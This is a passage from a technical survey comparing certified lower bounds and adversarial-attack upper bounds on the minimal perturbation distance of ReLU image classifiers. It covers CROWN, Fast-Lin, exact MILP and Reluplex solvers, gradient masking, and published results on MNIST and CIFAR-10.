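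CROWN's bound is exact in this case. At a radius ε above 0.2, the ReLU's input ranges from −ε − 0.2 to ε − 0.2. The ReLU has a negative weight, so CROWN replaces it with a line that bounds it from above and meets it at both ends of that range. The resulting bound on the margin is linear in x, so its smallest value is at x = −ε or x = ε, where it equals the true margin. The margin is 2 − 4.5ε at x = −ε and 1 − 0.5ε at x = ε, and both are positive for every ε below 4/9. So L = r* = 4/9, and the gap ratio of 4.5 is due entirely to the attack.

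Better tuning of the same search does not help. APGD_min's first estimate would be 1/0.5 = 2, which is the exact distance to the boundary on the right, but the boundary on the left is nearer. To the right of the origin, CW minimizes x² + λ(1 − 0.5x), which is smallest at x = λ/4. With λ below 8, the attack stops short of the boundary, and with λ of 8 or more it stops at x = 2. On the left, a λ of about 0.2 would have been enough to reach the boundary, but a run that starts at 0 never moves left, whatever λ it tries.

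A random start can help. Suppose PGD runs at radius 0.5 and picks its starting point uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. If the start is below −0.2, which happens 30% of the time, PGD follows the gradient left to x = −0.5, where the margin is −0.25 and the attack succeeds. From any other start it moves right to x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.75 and the attack fails. The chance that ten restarts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If that happens during a bisection, U ends at 0.5 or higher, at least 12.5% above r*.

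Those odds are good because there is only one input. If an attack had to start on the correct side in each of five independent pixels, with a 30% chance for each, only 0.24% of starts would work, and ten restarts would all fail about 98% of the time.

### Local minima, steps and restarts

No fast attack is guaranteed to avoid this sort of overshoot. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the minimal ℓ1 distance of a ReLU network to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The result applies to upper bounds as well as lower ones. But it describes the worst case, and attacks may do far better on networks trained in the ordinary way.

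Too few steps are the easiest problem to spot. If U is still falling when the run ends, the run was too short. A plateau in U is harder to interpret, because U levels off whether the attack has found the true minimum or only a local one. In the example above, U settles at 2 however long the attack runs.

Local minima are revealed when different starting points or attacks give different distances for the same image. To evaluate attacks, Scionis and colleagues run a pool of minimum-norm attacks on each image, with five random restarts where the attack allows them, and take the smallest distance found. An attack whose distances are well above these smallest distances is weak on that network.

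They then look for the combination of runs that comes close to the pool's best result with the fewest queries, adding whichever run gains most per query. In ℓ1, 9,300 of the 12,000 queries per image went to random restarts and only 100 to FMN's main run, so new starting points evidently helped more than longer runs.

The comparison uses an index that equals 100% when an attack matches the smallest distance the pool found for every image, and falls as the attack's distances grow. The baseline is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. On 13 robust models not used to choose the combination, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% in ℓ∞. In ℓ2 it did worse on some models, with a low of 93.7% on an ImageNet classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. On that model the combination reached 96.7% with 4,000 queries and 98.4% with 12,000. Some of AutoAttack's shortfall may be an artefact of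 the measurement, because AutoAttack tests one radius at a time and Scionis and colleagues had to interpolate its curve between ten radii.

The score compares an attack only with the others in the pool, so an attack can score near 100% and still overshoot. If every attack in the pool started from x = 0 in the example above, they would all return 2 and score 100%. On small enough networks, an exact verifier can show that an attack overshot by finding a counterexample closer than U.

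### The wrong target class

A targeted attack also gives an upper bound on the untargeted distance, but that bound may be loose. On a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues' average ℓ∞ upper bound was 0.086 when the target was the class with the second-highest probability, 0.129 for a random target, and 0.173 for the least likely class.

A class whose margin falls faster may be nearer than the runner-up, though the runner-up is a sensible first guess. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that for a linear classifier, the nearest class is the one with the smallest margin divided by the norm of the difference between its weights and the predicted class's weights.

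With ten classes, the remedy is to run a targeted attack toward each of the nine other classes and keep the smallest distance. If that is well below the distance from an untargeted run, the untargeted run was not heading for the nearest class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes this takes a lot of computation, and Scionis and colleagues try only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. How much targeted runs help depends on the norm. Their selection procedure gave targeted runs 4,700 of the 12,000 queries in ℓ2, only 100 in ℓ∞, and none in ℓ1.

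### A loss that goes flat

PGD often follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which training normally minimises, instead of the gradient of the margin. With two classes and a large margin m, the gradient of this loss is roughly proportional to e^−m. At m = 200 that is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack makes no progress.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 would turn a margin of 2 into 200. This would not change any decision or r*, but an attack on the cross-entropy loss might fail completely. Attacks on the margin avoid this failure. Auto-PGD has an alternative loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores does not change the loss.

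The check is to count the images whose gradient is exactly zero and run the attack with both losses. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues' combinations include APGD_min with each loss, so neither loss was redundant.

### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, uses "gradient masking" for any defence that works by making gradients useless to an attacker, on purpose or by accident. The gradient may be tiny, noisy or point in the wrong direction. Adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that relies on gradients can't find them, so U is too large.

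Defensive distillation, a well-documented case, trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, dividing the scores by a large constant during training and dropping the division afterwards. The scores are very large at test time, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes as described above. Papernot and colleagues, who proposed the method, reported that it cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to 0.5% on a digit classifier. Carlini and Wagner attacked the scores instead of the probabilities and succeeded on 100% of inputs, with or without distillation.

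A success rate does not measure how far away the adversarial examples were, so distillation may still have increased the distances a little. In Weng and colleagues' tests on a three-layer digit classifier, distillation raised Fast-Lin's average certified radius for random targets from 0.022 to 0.038, compared with 0.173 for adversarial training. A network can also have a larger certified radius merely because it is easier to certify.

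According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), detecting masking usually requires designing a stronger attack for the particular network, which takes time and is often far from obvious. Some warning signs are easier to check. One is an attack that uses no gradients beating one that does. Another is accuracy under attack that doesn't collapse at large radii. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, to which the network gives only one answer. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 10%, so an attack that leaves 40% of the images correctly classified has failed.

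### Goodfellow's criticism of CLEVER

CLEVER, a sampling-based estimate of the lower bound, was meant to be independent of any particular attack. Goodfellow objects that it depends on gradients, as gradient-based attacks do, so gradient masking misleads it in the same way.

His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an easily fooled network. The staircase rounds each pixel up to the next multiple of 1/255. Ordinary image files already contain only such multiples, so the network's outputs on them don't change, and every adversarial image file that fooled it before still does. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, which randomly sampled points almost surely miss, so every gradient CLEVER samples is zero. Its estimate of how fast the margin can change is therefore also zero, and the score rises to its cap, the sampling radius.

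CLEVER's theory applies only to Lipschitz functions, whose rate of change is bounded, so it excludes functions with jumps. Goodfellow addresses this by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small.

He also argues that the theory's conditions never hold on a real computer, because rounding makes every non-constant function change in small jumps. A saturated unit inside the network can unintentionally have the same effect as the staircase. CLEVER only estimates a bound and gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

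*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that saturated probabilities do not affect CLEVER, because it takes its gradients from the scores, and that sampling many random points is likely to get it out of a small region of masked gradients. This weakens the practical objection for ordinary networks, but the paper accepts that layers without usable derivatives, such as the staircase, remain a concern.

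Bound propagation does not have this difficulty with the staircase. The rounded value of a pixel always lies between x and x + 1/255, so two parallel lines enclose the function, and CROWN can propagate them through the network as it does for any other activation. The lines loosen the bound slightly, but the resulting radius is still a proven lower bound L.

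## How wide the interval is on trained networks

Weng and colleagues computed a certificate and an attack distance for six fully connected ReLU networks trained normally, without adversarial examples. Three of the networks classify MNIST digits and three classify CIFAR-10 images. Weng and colleagues skipped misclassified images, picked a random target class for each of the others, and averaged each distance over 100 images. Zhang and colleagues later ran CROWN on the same networks, images and targets, so both certificates can be compared with the same attack distance. All distances in this table are in ℓ∞.

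| Network | L, Fast-Lin | L, CROWN | U | U/L, Fast-Lin | U/L, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 0.1291 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.02216 | 0.02576 | 0.1484 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 0.1303 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 0.0235 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 0.0187 | 20.7 | 16.4 |
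| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0218 | 16.3 | 12.9 |

With Fast-Lin, the average upper bound is between 4 and 21 times the average lower bound. On CIFAR-10, the certified radii are too small to matter for ordinary image files, in which brightness changes in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Fast-Lin's average certified radius on the six-layer network is less than a quarter of a step, so a ball of that radius contains no other image file. The attack's average distance is nearly five steps.

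### Depth and the number of neurons

On MNIST the gap ratio nearly quadruples between two layers and four, almost entirely because L falls. Fast-Lin's average lower bound drops from 0.0308 to 0.0082, while U rises from 0.129 to 0.148 and then returns to 0.130. Fast-Lin's bound is 2.7 times as large for the three-layer network as for the four-layer one, although their attack bounds are similar and they are about equally accurate, at 98.5% and 98.6%. r* may have shrunk with depth even though U did not, but the attack would then have to overshoot r* by far more on four layers than on two.

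More neurons per layer also widen the interval, mainly by increasing the attack distance. Weng and colleagues ran the same comparison on toy MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. With two layers the ratio was 2.6, against 4.2 for the network with 1,024 neurons per layer, and with three layers it was 3.5 against 6.7. Fast-Lin's L is nearly the same at both sizes (0.0309 and 0.0308 with two layers, 0.0229 and 0.0222 with three), but the attack distance is larger for the 1,024-neuron networks, by about 60% with two layers and 83% with three. If the attack distances are close to the truth, the larger networks are more robust and the certificates don't reflect the improvement.

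Depth and layer size change together across the CIFAR-10 networks, so their effects can't be separated. The seven-layer network has a smaller ratio than the six-layer one, but its layers are half as large.

### ℓ2 and ℓ1

The same networks and images give the following averages in the other two norms, with Fast-Lin as the certificate.

| Network | ℓ2: L | ℓ2: U | ℓ2: U/L | ℓ1: L | ℓ1: U | ℓ1: U/L |
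|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.633 | 1.878 | 3.0 | 3.882 | 17.26 | 4.4 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.439 | 2.039 | 4.6 | 2.599 | 17.80 | 6.8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.189 | 1.892 | 10.0 | 1.576 | 17.20 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.077 | 0.950 | 12.4 | 1.189 | 21.64 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.041 | 0.764 | 18.5 | 0.722 | 17.16 | 23.8 |
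| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.059 | 0.973 | 16.4 | 0.865 | 22.18 | 25.7 |

The ratio grows with depth on MNIST in every norm. It is smaller in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞ on every network except the seven-layer one, where the two are about equal. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ1 ratios are the largest of all. CROWN lowers the ℓ2 ratios to between 2.7 and 14.6 and the ℓ1 ratios to between 4.1 and 20.3. On the two-layer MNIST network in ℓ1, Fast-Lip gives a better certificate than either, with an average radius of 5.10 and a ratio of 3.4.

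Part of the difference between norms may come from the attacks, since U came from CW in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but from EAD in ℓ1. Scionis and colleagues found that random restarts helped ℓ1 attacks more than longer runs did. If EAD often stopped at a local minimum, some of the extra ℓ1 width on CIFAR-10 comes from U overestimating the minimal distance.

### The choice of target class

All the ratios so far are for random target classes. Weng and colleagues also report untargeted distances for two networks, and the ℓ∞ results depend heavily on the target.

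| Target | MNIST, 3 layers: L | U | U/L | CIFAR-10, 5 layers: L | U | U/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class (untargeted) | 0.01808 | 0.0993 | 5.5 | 0.00136 | 0.0095 | 7.0 |
| Second most probable class | 0.01830 | 0.1037 | 5.7 | 0.00137 | 0.0095 | 6.9 |
| Random class | 0.02216 | 0.1484 | 6.7 | 0.00170 | 0.0235 | 13.8 |
| Least likely class | 0.02432 | 0.1777 | 7.3 | 0.00188 | 0.0342 | 18.2 |

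On the CIFAR-10 network, the attack distance to the least likely class is 3.6 times the distance to any wrong class, but the certified radius is only 38% larger. The gap ratio is therefore 18 for the least likely class and 7 for any wrong class.

A likely reason is that bound propagation loosens faster than the radius grows. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable and widens the range of each one, so the proven margin falls more and more steeply. Suppose the true margin falls in proportion to ε while the proven margin falls in proportion to ε³. A rival class with twice the starting margin is then twice as far away, but its certified radius is only 26% larger, because that radius grows with the cube root of the starting margin.

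The untargeted row is the relevant one for judging how robust a network is at an image. The random-target ratios that people usually cite from this work overstate the untargeted gap by about a fifth on the MNIST network and by a factor of two on the CIFAR-10 network.

### What CROWN and linear programming changed

CROWN helps most on the networks with the widest gaps. For random targets in ℓ∞, its average L exceeds Fast-Lin's by 9% with two layers, 16% with three and 21% with four. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the gain is 25% to 27%. Across the three norms, CROWN gains 19% to 26% on the two networks in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, a four-layer MNIST network and a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

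These gains are small compared with the gap. Raising L by 21% divides the ratio by 1.21, which lowers it from 15.8 to 13.1 for the four-layer MNIST network. CROWN's L would have to increase by a further factor of 6.5 to bring that ratio down to 2 against the same attack distance.

Weng and colleagues also tried a linear program on the two smaller MNIST networks. It uses Fast-Lin's ranges for the hidden neurons and then solves the final step exactly, given the relaxation. In ℓ∞ this raised L by about 10% and took 133 times as long on the two-layer network, 20.8 seconds per image instead of 0.16. CROWN later reached 0.0335 on that network, slightly below the linear program's 0.0339, and 0.0258 on the three-layer network, above the linear program's 0.0243. CROWN can exceed the linear program because it also tightens the ranges of the hidden neurons.

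### A second study with smaller ratios

Salman and colleagues measured the same interval in ℓ∞ a year later and found it much narrower. They trained some networks ordinarily, some on adversarial examples from PGD, and some with an objective built on Wong and Kolter's certificate. For the upper bound, they ran PGD inside a search over the radius. They computed lower bounds with three certificates: Wong and Kolter's fast one, which gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin; one that solves a linear program only for the last step; and one that solves a linear program for every neuron in the network.

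The researchers used only ten images from each dataset because of the computing time. A network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 linear programs per image. At about ten seconds per program, ten images would take one processor some 11 days, and the researchers had many networks to test.

On MNIST, the upper bound U was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound L for networks trained ordinarily or adversarially. The ratio was below 1.5 for networks trained with the certificate, since such training favours networks that are easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for every network, regardless of training method. Untrained, randomly initialised networks gave similar results.

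The more compute-intensive certificates raised L but did not close the gap. The search for their radii had a tolerance of 5% of the fast certificate's L, so it may have slightly understated their advantage.

### Why the two studies disagree

Salman and colleagues' ratio of at most 2 on CIFAR-10 is far below the other study's 14 to 21. The certificates cannot explain the difference, because both studies used the same fast one. The attacks cannot explain it either, because PGD tended to give a larger U than CW, which should have made Salman and colleagues' ratios larger.

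The choice of target accounts for part of the difference. Salman and colleagues measured the untargeted distance, and in the table above, switching from a random target to an untargeted distance lowers the ratio from 13.8 to 7.0 on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. A factor of 3.5 remains between 7.0 and 2.

The networks also differ in architecture. Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models were convolutional, so each neuron in the early layers takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Their smallest had two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer of 100 neurons. Weng and colleagues' networks had five to seven fully connected layers. Under an ℓ∞ perturbation, the range of a first-layer neuron is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and a neuron with 48 weights may well have a smaller sum than one with 3,072. This is only a plausible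 explanation, since neither study varied the architecture while holding everything else fixed.

Convolution alone does not make the interval tight. *CNN-Cert* (2018), which extends bound propagation to convolutional networks, found a significant gap between the attack distances and every certificate it tested on them. In Salman and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the ratio was at most 5 for all the ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, including fully connected ones with nine hidden layers of 100 or 500 neurons, so depth alone does not make the interval very wide. Weng and colleagues' four-layer MNIST network had a ratio of 12.1 even for the second most probable class. Its layers were larger, but it was also trained differently, and the two studies cannot separate the effects of layer size and training.

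### Ratio of averages against median ratio

The ratios in the tables above divide the average U by the average L, whereas Salman and colleagues report the median gap across images. The two summaries can differ a lot on the same data, as an example with five invented images shows.

| Image | L | U | U/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
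| 4 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 23 |

The average L is 0.012 and the average U is 0.060, so the ratio of averages is 5. The median ratio is 2.5. A study could correctly report either ratio as the width of the interval.

The ratio of averages is itself a weighted average of the individual ratios, with each image's L as its weight:

ΣUᵢ / ΣLᵢ = Σ (Lᵢ / ΣLⱼ) × (Uᵢ / Lᵢ).

An image with a large certified radius therefore counts for more, and a very large ratio at an image with a tiny L counts for less than in a plain average of the ratios, which is 7.8 here. The median does not depend on how extreme the largest ratios are.

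The median ratio can also be larger than the ratio of averages. Suppose one image has L = 0.10 and U = 0.11, and two others have L = 0.01 and U = 0.05. The ratio of averages is 1.75, but the median ratio is 5. The pattern in the five-image table seems more likely for ordinarily trained networks, because U varied far more than L when the target changed, and it may do the same from image to image. If so, the choice of summary explains some of the disagreement, but calculating how much would require the individual distances.

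Ten images are also few for estimating a median. For ten independent draws, the interval from the second-smallest value to the second-largest contains the true median with a probability of about 98%, but the interval from the third-smallest to the third-largest does so with a probability of only 89%. A 95% confidence interval between symmetrically placed values can therefore leave out at most the smallest and largest values in the sample. Small samples seem to do less harm to averages. *CNN-Cert* used ten random images and targets for most of its tests, repeated some of them with 100, and got similar averages.

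### What the old ratios mean for newer verifiers

For the networks and images that Weng and colleagues tested, the ratios they reported are upper limits. Every L they certified remains a valid lower bound and every U a valid upper bound, so a better verifier or attack can only narrow each interval. CROWN already did so, and α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the lower lines for each proof, can do at least as well as CROWN if it starts from CROWN's slopes and keeps the best bound. A ratio of 16 for a four-layer digit classifier therefore describes Fast-Lin in 2018, not the width that a current verifier would leave.

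Other networks may have higher ratios. The largest network in the first table has six layers of 2,048 neurons, and the trend with depth on MNIST gives no reason to expect a narrower interval on a larger network with the same training and certificate.

Newer tools still leave a gap. In the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues, the verifier certified none of the ten images it tried on the adversarially trained network, although most test images survived AutoAttack at the same budget of 2/255. For many images, 2/255 therefore probably lies between L and U. But a count at one budget does not determine the ratio U/L. An image is undecided at 2/255 if L = 1.9/255 and U = 2.1/255, a ratio of 1.1, or if L = 0.2/255 and U = 8/255, a ratio of 40.

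## Which end is at fault: evidence from exact solvers

We need the exact value of r* to tell how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the certificate. Exact solvers can compute it if the network is small or easy to verify.

### How a solver finds r*

An unstable ReLU is linear once we fix whether it is on or off, so an exact solver splits the problem into these two cases. For a ReLU with input z, the "on" case requires z ≥ 0 and sets the output to z, and the "off" case requires z ≤ 0 and sets the output to 0. If the solver splits every unstable neuron, each remaining case is a linear program. Usually a relaxation settles many cases before every neuron is split.

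An exact solver can prove that the two-neuron network from earlier is robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, whereas Fast-Lin and CROWN could not certify any radius above 1/3. The network's margin is 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At 0.4, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 1 − 3ε = −0.2, which does not prove robustness, so the solver splits the first neuron into two cases. If it is off, only the second ReLU remains, and its upper line is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. If it is on, the relaxed bound is still −0.2, so the solver splits the second neuron too. The margin is then 1 − 2x₁ with both neurons on and 1 − x₁ − x₂ with only the first on, and both are at least 0.2. These three cases complete the proof. At 0.6 the solver finds the counterexample x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0, so r* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and further trials converge on 0.5.

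Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, with rules for ReLU constraints, and it splits a neuron only when those rules fail to settle its state. The other main approach is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables of a linear program must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and tie the output y to the input z with four constraints:

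y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle between the ReLU and the straight line joining its ends. Bound propagation uses this same relaxation, and the solver starts from it. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, a MILP solver can also minimise the perturbation size directly, without bisecting on the radius.

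### Where exact solving stops

Weng and colleagues could run Reluplex only on digit classifiers with fewer than about 100 neurons. MIPVerify, the MILP solver from Tjeng and colleagues, found ℓ∞ distances on the same small networks 100 to 1,000 times faster. Much of its speed comes from tight bounds l and u on each neuron's input. On one convolutional digit classifier, it took 3.5 seconds per image with these bounds and about 4,600 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of |l| and u.

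The total number of neurons is a poor guide to what a solver can handle. Tjeng and colleagues tested two classifiers with the same 4,804 ReLUs at a radius of 0.1. The one trained with Wong and Kolter's certificate had about 121 possibly unstable neurons per image, and the one trained on adversarial examples had 546. The solver took 136 seconds per image on the second, nearly forty times as long as on the first. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, also trained with the certificate, it took 15 seconds per image and hit its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of images.

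Salman and colleagues gave MIPVerify an hour per image on a digit classifier with just 200 hidden neurons, trained without a defence. At a radius of 0.05, it left about 41% of the test images undecided. So the exact evidence comes from very small networks and from larger ones trained in a way that leaves few neurons unstable.

### The gap on two toy networks

In Weng and colleagues' toy digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, the certificate caused almost all of the gap. The table compares this network with its three-layer counterpart in ℓ∞, with averages over 100 images and random target classes.

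| Hidden layers | L, Fast-Lin | r*, Reluplex | U, CW | r*/L | U/r* | Certificate's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.5 | 1.04 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.0 | 1.19 | 86% |

The last column uses logarithms because the two factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The certificate's share is log(r*/L) divided by log(U/L). If the factors were equal, this share would be 50%.

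The most compute-intensive certificate in the comparison, which solves a linear program for every neuron, raises L to 0.0319 and 0.0246. The true distances are still 2.4 and 2.8 times as large, so the certificate's share of the gap hardly changes. Tjeng and colleagues recomputed the distances on both networks with MIPVerify and also found that the best ℓ∞ certificate reached less than half the true distance.

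The attack's error also grows, from 4% to 19%, when the network has one more layer. Two networks are too few to call this a trend, but if it continued, the attack's error would matter much more on deep networks.

Reluplex gives no exact distance in ℓ2, but the linear programs give a tighter lower bound on it than Fast-Lin does. On the two-layer network, the linear programs certify an average distance of 0.918, Fast-Lin certifies 0.628, and CW finds 1.196. The true average is at least 0.918, so Fast-Lin is too low by a factor of at least 1.46 and CW is too high by a factor of at most 1.30. Fast-Lin is therefore the larger source of the gap here too. On the three-layer network the same argument is inconclusive, because Fast-Lin is too low by a factor of at least 1.53 but CW could be too high by a factor of as much as 1.73.

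### Measuring the overshoot of one attack

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to test how close CW gets to the true minimum distance. They trained a digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons, once ordinarily and once on adversarial examples. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, they ran CW and then used Reluplex to search for a closer adversarial example, bisecting between zero and CW's distance until the interval was narrower than 0.001.

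Reluplex originally handled only ℓ∞. Writing |x| as ReLU(2x) − x extends it to ℓ1, but this adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and makes the search much slower. The table covers only the cases that Reluplex finished.

| Training | Norm | Finished, of 90 | Average CW distance | Average exact distance | Average improvement on CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
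| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column is the average of the improvements in individual cases, so it does not match the ratio of the two distances. Carlini and colleagues disregard the row with six finished cases, which they consider too few to mean anything.

An average of 12% is small next to the factor of 2.5 to 3 for Fast-Lin on similar networks. But in many individual cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than CW's, so CW overshot by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. This happened because gradient descent got stuck in a local minimum. It found the true nearest example when the researchers first moved the image slightly towards it, but random first steps did not help much.

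When CW did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly on that image for others too. For one image of a 9, on the adversarially trained network, the exact examples were 21% to 47% closer to the original than CW's across the targets. For such an image, all nine targeted attacks may overestimate the minimal distance, which would make the untargeted estimate too large as well. Averages over many images hide this, but it matters when judging how robust the network is at a particular input.

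The cases that Reluplex finished had unusually close adversarial examples, so its exact figures are not typical. On the ordinarily trained network, CW's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished cases and 0.063 for all 90, which puts the average for the 52 unfinished ones at about 0.078. In the unfinished cases, Reluplex had improved on CW by only about 2% on average when time ran out, but it might have found closer examples with more time.

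CW's error barely affected the comparison between the two networks. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the exact average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the average distance found by CW from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. But in seven of the 35 cases, the adversarially trained network had a closer adversarial example than the ordinary network did.

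### A larger comparison with a pool of attacks

Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a similar test on far more images in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They trained three small architectures on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, each in three versions: with ordinary training, with training on PGD's adversarial examples, and with that adversarial training plus pruning and a penalty on unstable ReLUs. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. On roughly 2,250 images per dataset, the researchers ran six attacks, including CW and PGD, along with random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example. They then used MIPVerify to search for the true untargeted ℓ∞ minimum. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

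The pool's average distance was 4.1% above the exact average on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. A lighter setting of the same attacks, which ran in about eight hours on a desktop computer, gave 4.7% and 2.0%. The extra computation made almost no difference, so the remaining error probably came from local minima that the whole pool shared.

Averages of 2% to 4% are clearly better than CW's 12%, but the studies differ in networks, targets and number of attacks, so the pool of attacks may not be the reason. Marro and Lombardi also report that the difference was below 1/255 for 98% of CIFAR-10 images, but an error of that size can be large relative to the distance. The average untargeted attack distance on Weng and colleagues' five-layer CIFAR-10 network was 0.0095, and 1/255 is about 40% of that.

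The errors were also very regular. A straight line fitted to the attack distances predicted the exact ones with an average R² above 0.99, and Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the attack's overestimate. But fitting the line requires exact distances, so the correction can be fitted only where those are already known. Using it on a larger network would assume that the attack overestimates distances there by the same proportion.

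MIPVerify did not reach the optimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples, and the researchers left these out. If the pool overshot the missing CIFAR-10 examples by 50%, the overall average error would rise from about 2% to about 10%. To match Fast-Lin's error on the toy networks, the pool would have to overshoot the missing examples by a factor of around ten.

### Errors at a fixed budget

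Exact solvers can also check attack and certificate results reported as percentages. Papers that do this usually report the robust error, which is 100% minus the true robust accuracy, so an attack can only underestimate it and a certificate can only overestimate it.

Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image has an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ budget for several MNIST classifiers. The first network in the table has two layers of 200 neurons. The others share the convolutional architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, and each was trained to be robust at the budget in its row.

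| Training | Budget | PGD finds | Exact robust error | Earlier certificate allows | Missed by PGD, in points | Added by the certificate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Certificate | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Certificate | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Certificate | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 3.1 | 9.2 |
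| Certificate | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 9.8 | 13.5 |

The certificate is the larger source of error in every row, but PGD's share of the gap grows from about a sixth at a budget of 0.1 to more than two fifths at 0.4. At 0.4, PGD fails to find an existing adversarial example for nearly 10% of test images.

Most of PGD's misses were images whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that fewer starting points lead PGD to an adversarial example as r* approaches ε. Such a miss may correspond to a small error in distance. If r* is 0.098, PGD could fail at 0.1 and succeed at 0.105, which would put U only 7% too high, but the image would still count as a complete failure in the table.

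This also means that a network can appear robust to PGD while remaining vulnerable. Tjeng and colleagues point out that this would happen if most of the network's adversarial examples lay just within the budget.

### When the exact solver runs out of time

MILP often fails to finish on ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, and then gives a range for the robust error. The lower end includes only the adversarial examples it found, and the upper end also includes the images it could not settle. Salman and colleagues ran PGD, MILP and their linear programs on digit classifiers with two layers of 100 neurons. "LP" in the table is their tightest certificate, computed by solving a linear program for every neuron.

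| Training | Budget | PGD | MILP | LP | Most PGD can have missed, in points | Least LP can have added, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 5.3 | 11.9 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 18.5 | 27.2 |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 3.4 | 12.9 |
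| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 28.3 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 40.7 | 3.9 |
| Certificate | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Certificate | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Certificate | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Certificate | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 1.3 | 0.5 |

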